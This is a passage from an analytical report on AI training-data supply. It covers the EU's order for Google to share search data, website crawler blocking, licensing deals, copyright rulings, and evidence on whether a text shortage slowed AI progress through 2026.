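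On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued a binding decision on how Google must comply. It did not find that Google had broken the law, and it imposed no fine. Google must now share what users typed, which results they saw and in what order, what they clicked and how long they stayed, in daily batches at least seven days old. The data covers Google's AI-written answers in search, but the Commission postponed a decision on Google's Gemini chatbot.

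The new method of anonymising the data has four main steps:

- Google removes account names, internet addresses, exact times and similar identifiers.
- It checks each part of a query separately. A word, name or address passes if more than 50 signed-in users have included it in their queries over 13 months. Google drops any query with a part that fails, along with unusually long queries.
- It groups people by location, language and device. If a group has fewer than 1,000 users that day, Google reports only their country, and if the group is still too small, it removes the queries.
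- It links at most three related queries from the same person.

Under the old rule, the query "bus from dundrum to red cow", a journey across Dublin, would be removed unless 30 people had typed exactly those words. Under the new rule, it is kept if each word is common enough, even if only one person ever made that search. The Commission calculates that this step removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries.

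Google says its engineers identified several people in less than two hours when they tested an earlier version. The Commission replied that the testing had lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers, and that Google had picked out worst cases. The Commission's own experts tried to link separate queries from the same person. With queries on similar topics in a group of 1,000, they succeeded as little as 10% of the time. However, their report gave one success rate as 20% when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission relies partly on contracts and yearly audits to cover the remaining risk.

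The European Commission states in *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of official questions and answers, that recipients "cannot use the data to train general-purpose AI models", which matches press reports. According to PPC Land, a footnote in the decision also rules out training the general language model behind a chatbot. But recipients may train models that rank and retrieve web pages, and improve how a chatbot searches the web. They may also fine-tune chatbot models for that purpose if they test that the models don't reproduce the data. The line between improving a search tool and improving a general model could be hard to enforce.

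This restriction matches the Commission's reasoning. The Commission describes ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot as having innovative language models, but thinks Google's chatbots are better at finding things on the web because of Google's search data. If that is right, the missing data holds back rival chatbots' web search but not their language models. The Commission also drew on ratings from companies that would receive the data and so have an interest in calling it essential.

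Search engines and chatbots that search the web can apply for Google's data if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. They also need two years of service there or, if the company is less than two years old, more than €50 million in investment. Google may charge only the extra cost of sharing plus a limited return, with a higher margin for the very largest buyers. It previously asked between €1.6 million and €9.9 million for three months of data.

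| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main data | List of indexed pages, and user data behind two ranking models | Queries, rankings, views and clicks |
| Frequency | At least two releases | Daily batches |
| Training general AI models | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Price | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing plus a capped return |
| Position | Still in preparation in autumn 2026 | Due to start in January 2027 |

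Google appealed against the EU's search-data order at the EU's General Court on 28 September, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026). It has also asked the court to suspend the order (The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)). If the court agrees, the order's January start will be delayed.

### Websites that shut out crawlers

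While regulators are opening Google's records, website owners are restricting access to pages that anyone could once collect. They mostly use robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers are asked to avoid, but crawlers can ignore it.

For *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, checked the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 websites whose text appears in three widely used training sets. It used archived copies to see how the rules had changed. Between 2023 and 2024, sites holding about 5% of the text in C4, one of these sets, began to forbid AI crawlers completely. For the most important and actively maintained sites, the share was 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, often on sites whose robots.txt files allowed it.

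Restrictions would have a modest effect on when developers run out of training text. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year and every developer obeys the rules, losing 5% of the stock brings that date forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% brings it forward by about eight months. The loss of quality may matter more, because news sites and forums are among the most likely to object and are also where new information appears. Developers still have old copies of many of these pages, so a restriction added today mostly takes away future text.

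Blocking has become easier since the audit. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It also started testing a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for each visit.

Google is unusual because its search crawler has access to nearly every website, as the Commission notes in its decision. A site that blocked the crawler would disappear from Google's results. Website owners can tell Google not to train Gemini on their pages without leaving search. But Google's search division could still train its own AI products on those pages, according to testimony in the Mehta case by Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, which Bloomberg reported in May 2025. A document shown in court described a dataset of 160 billion tokens from which Google had removed 80 billion because publishers had opted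 out. That is a much larger share than the 5% in C4, but one dataset isn't enough to tell how much Google loses overall.

### Licences and refusals

Developers can pay for access to data. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's deal with the newspaper group News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 for $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Wall Street Journal.

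As with expert data, sellers have little reason to grant exclusive rights. Reddit also licensed its posts to OpenAI, and the academic publisher Informa described its 2024 deal with Microsoft as non-exclusive. But non-exclusive licensing can still shut out companies that have no deal. In July 2024, 404 Media found that Google was the only major search engine still showing recent Reddit posts, because Reddit had blocked crawlers whose owners had no agreement with it. Reddit said this wasn't a result of the Google deal and that it was talking to other search engines.

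Developers couldn't replace open text with licensed text at the prices some publishers have obtained. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 a book for three years of use. A book of 100,000 words contains about 125,000 tokens, so it would take about 120 million books to match the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. At $5,000 each, they would cost $600 billion, and there aren't that many digital books. Licences make more sense for recent news or specialist writing that a developer can't get elsewhere.

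### Copyright rulings and settlements

Whether developers need licences at all depends on copyright law. In the United States they rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Three American judges ruled on this in 2025:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February against Ross, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on summaries owned by Thomson Reuters. The two companies competed directly, and Ross's product wasn't a generative model.
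- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June that training a language model on books was fair use. So was buying printed books and scanning them. Downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library was not.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought that training on protected work without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

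Anthropic settled with the authors in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement compensates authors for piracy, so it doesn't set a price for training. Alsup's reasoning would let a company train lawfully on books it buys and scans, which would cost far less. At $15 per second-hand copy, including scanning, seven million books would cost about $105 million.

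The difference has encouraged rights holders to focus on how developers got their data. In January 2026 music publishers sued Anthropic, accusing it of illegally downloading more than 20,000 songs, and they put the possible damages above $3 billion.

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model's parameters weren't an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. A week later, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and infringed the rights of their writers. Both rulings came from courts of first instance, so appeals could change the position in either country.

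### Why small developers lose most

A ruling that requires every developer to license its training text would be the most serious legal limit on the whole field. Restrictions so far have mostly raised costs, which large firms can pay. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was about 12% of the $13 billion it raised from investors in the same month. Thomson Reuters refused to give Ross a licence because Ross was a competitor. Ross closed in early 2021, four years before the court ruled in their case, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

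Crawler blocks also affect some AI developers more than others. Websites in the Data Provenance audit blocked OpenAI's crawler most often, but OpenAI can buy licences and hire people to write new data. Universities and small companies often depend on Common Crawl, and many sites now block its crawler too.

Even the orders meant to help Google's rivals suit medium-sized companies better than small ones. European recipients have to keep the data in a separate secure system and pass an audit before they receive any data and another every year. As part of the price, each recipient pays an equal share of the common costs, whatever its size. The Commission accepts that some genuine newcomers won't meet its thresholds, and suggests that they may get better search results from larger recipients instead.

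## Forecasts of a slowdown and what happened afterwards

If a shortage of data limits AI, it should eventually affect the pace of progress. In late 2024 many people thought it already had.

### The reports of late 2024

The first report was Palazzolo's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, published by The Information in November 2024. It concerned Orion, which OpenAI released three months later as GPT-4.5. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It also wasn't reliably better at coding. OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short. Another summary, *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, adds that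 Orion matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training, so the disappointment was with the gains from the remaining training.

Other developers seemed to have similar trouble. Bloomberg Businessweek's *AI Giants Seek New Tactics Now That ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Is Gone* reported in December that some Google software had fallen short of internal expectations and that a long-awaited Anthropic model was late. It attributed these problems to the difficulty of finding new human-made data and the enormous cost of each model.

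Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made the broadest claim that month at NeurIPS, a large research conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, because computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he compared training data to a fossil fuel and expected agents and synthetic data to come next. According to a news report reprinted by Low (2024), he said that existing data could still take AI further.

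The heads of the two leading start-ups disagreed with forecasts of a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that at every stage of scaling, critics had found a new reason to expect a halt, and that running out of data was only the latest. Time noted that everyone involved had something to gain from their position. A slowdown could frighten Altman's and Amodei's investors, while Sutskever's new company had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less.

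| Who | Prediction | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | Orion would be a smaller step than GPT-4, and developers would put more effort into post-training | The next model |
| Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry | Progress was already "stuck", possibly for lack of fresh data | November 2024 |
| Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | Progress would get harder | 2025 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Pretraining in its existing form would end | None |
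| Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI | Scaling alone might not be enough, but progress overall need not slow | None |
| Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | There was no wall, and scaling would probably continue | None |

Few of these predictions included a date, and none included a threshold for what would count as a slowdown. Marcus's is the easiest to test because he said progress had already stopped.

### Capability scores since then

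The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks into one score. According to Globaia, which plots the index, Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index.

| Model | Release | Score |
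|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score rose by about 24 points in 21 months, or 14 points a year. According to Epoch AI, progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, some months before the reports about Orion. At the earlier pace, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 155. So the prediction that progress as a whole had stalled was wrong, and Altman was right if he meant overall progress.

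Pichai's prediction is harder to judge. The best score rose by about 12 points a year from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro and by about 16 a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Astra. That fits the view that 2025 was harder, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so the difference between the two rates may be noise.

The index also mixes companies that sped up at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in late 2026 that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores followed their old trend until late 2025 and then began rising about twice as fast. The blogger thinks both companies may have had the same one-off gain from large-scale RL, with Anthropic's coming later. METR instead estimates that greater use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes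 its own successor?* (2026).

Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, in which the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. This makes the index a less reliable measure of useful work, but it doesn't support the claim that progress stopped in 2024.

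### Pretraining stalled while scores rose

The index can't show whether a lack of text was slowing progress, because developers had found other ways to improve their models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, so it also used more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first such models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way.

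Direct evidence on pretraining arrived only in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures measure how well each base model, before any RL, predicts text that OpenAI kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. Pachocki proposed that developers use these figures to agree on common limits.

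Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the perplexity curve is nearly flat in the middle, with little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not measure the effect of the RL stage. A Chinese news report on his post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he used. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

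| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | 0.876 | 137 |

These numbers fit The Information's account of Orion well. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, but o1 had already gained more than 15 points without better pretraining. The shift to post-training that the report described also happened. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. They had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

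Pretraining slowed at OpenAI, but the overall index score still rose faster than before. A shortage of text could still have slowed that rise. If it did so by 3 points a year, the index would have risen by 17 points a year without the shortage, but people could only observe the actual rise of 14. The same reasoning applies to labels and private data.

### Was a shortage of text the cause?

The stall came before text was expected to run short. Villalobos and colleagues projected that public text would run out between 2026 and 2032. Most of the training sets developers disclosed in 2024 and 2025 were much smaller than even the low estimates of the stock of public text. A shortage of high-quality text could still have contributed, and the GPT-4.5 team described some of its research as limited by data.

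Later results suggest that the supply of text wasn't a hard limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, which one of OpenAI's recent models has reached, would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. The public web can't have grown much in the months after February, so more public text probably doesn't explain the faster fall.

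According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The LessWrong user gw makes a similar argument in more detail in *gw's Shortform* (2026), saying that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. On this account, engineering problems caused most of the stall, which is closer to the complexity claim than to the data claim. gw calls this the explanation to beat but doesn't claim to be certain.

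A figure from Kaplan's post also makes a shortage of text less likely at Anthropic. IT之家 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would use about 18 trillion tokens. At ten times that ratio it would use about 58 trillion, still less than the rough figure of 100 trillion for unique public text. Only extreme overtraining would exceed that figure. At about a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio, for example, the total would be about 180 trillion.

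The OpenAI curve has weaknesses of its own:

- The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the curve measures how well models predict code. Prose or scientific writing could look different.
- The sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.
- OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that.

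Even an accurate curve wouldn't show why the loss fell, because synthetic data, licensed data and better filtering could all lower it without any growth in the web.

### What was scarce in 2024

In November 2024 Erdil told Time that the shortage of good data was worst in reasoning and mathematics. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make some of their largest gains in those two areas, so the shortage was probably real but didn't last. Erdil also said that developers would have to find different innovations each time they scaled up, which is roughly what happened.

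In late 2024, Shayne Longpre, who leads the Data Provenance Initiative, told Nature that he strongly suspected a shortage of text was already limiting progress. In the same article, the security researcher Andy Zou suggested that models which have read most of the internet may not need more data and could improve by reflecting on what they know. OpenAI's reasoning models partly support Zou's view, since o1 and o3 improved greatly on the same pretraining. But they also needed a different kind of data, because they learned from large numbers of new tasks.

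### What experts expect now

Expert surveys usually ask when AI will reach some level of ability, not which input will hold it back. Epoch AI's 2022 staff poll, the source of the 20% figure, is an exception, but it reflects a small group's opinion from before ChatGPT and concerns growth in compute, not capability.

The most prominent recent statement that data is a limit comes from Stanford's AI100 project, which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 12-member panel published its report on 10 November 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's view that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase, so it predicts a change of method more than a halt. It warned that its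 report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and twelve days later OpenAI published the curve that shows its pretraining improving faster than before.

OpenAI expects progress to accelerate. Pachocki thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI systems helping to find them. Mowshowitz also expects progress to keep accelerating. Kaplan objects to limits on pretraining loss. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic warns that developers under such a limit would get more out of RL and spend the time finding better ways to train. A shortage of text would give them the same incentives, and something similar seems to have happened in 2024 and 2025.

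Others expect slower progress wherever feedback is poor, regardless of what happens to pretraining. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion column, argues that AI does best in fields with plenty of data and quick, clear feedback, such as coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, and will probably achieve much less in fields such as cancer research, where results are slow and messy. Reed expects a slower AI takeoff for a similar reason, and Forethought's position is between his and OpenAI's.

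Growth in RL could also slow. Developers were able to expand it very quickly while it used only a small part of their compute. Once it uses as much as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as total compute, unless developers cut back on pretraining. If most of the gain since 2024 came from the rapid expansion of RL, the index should start to rise more slowly even if tasks and text remain plentiful.
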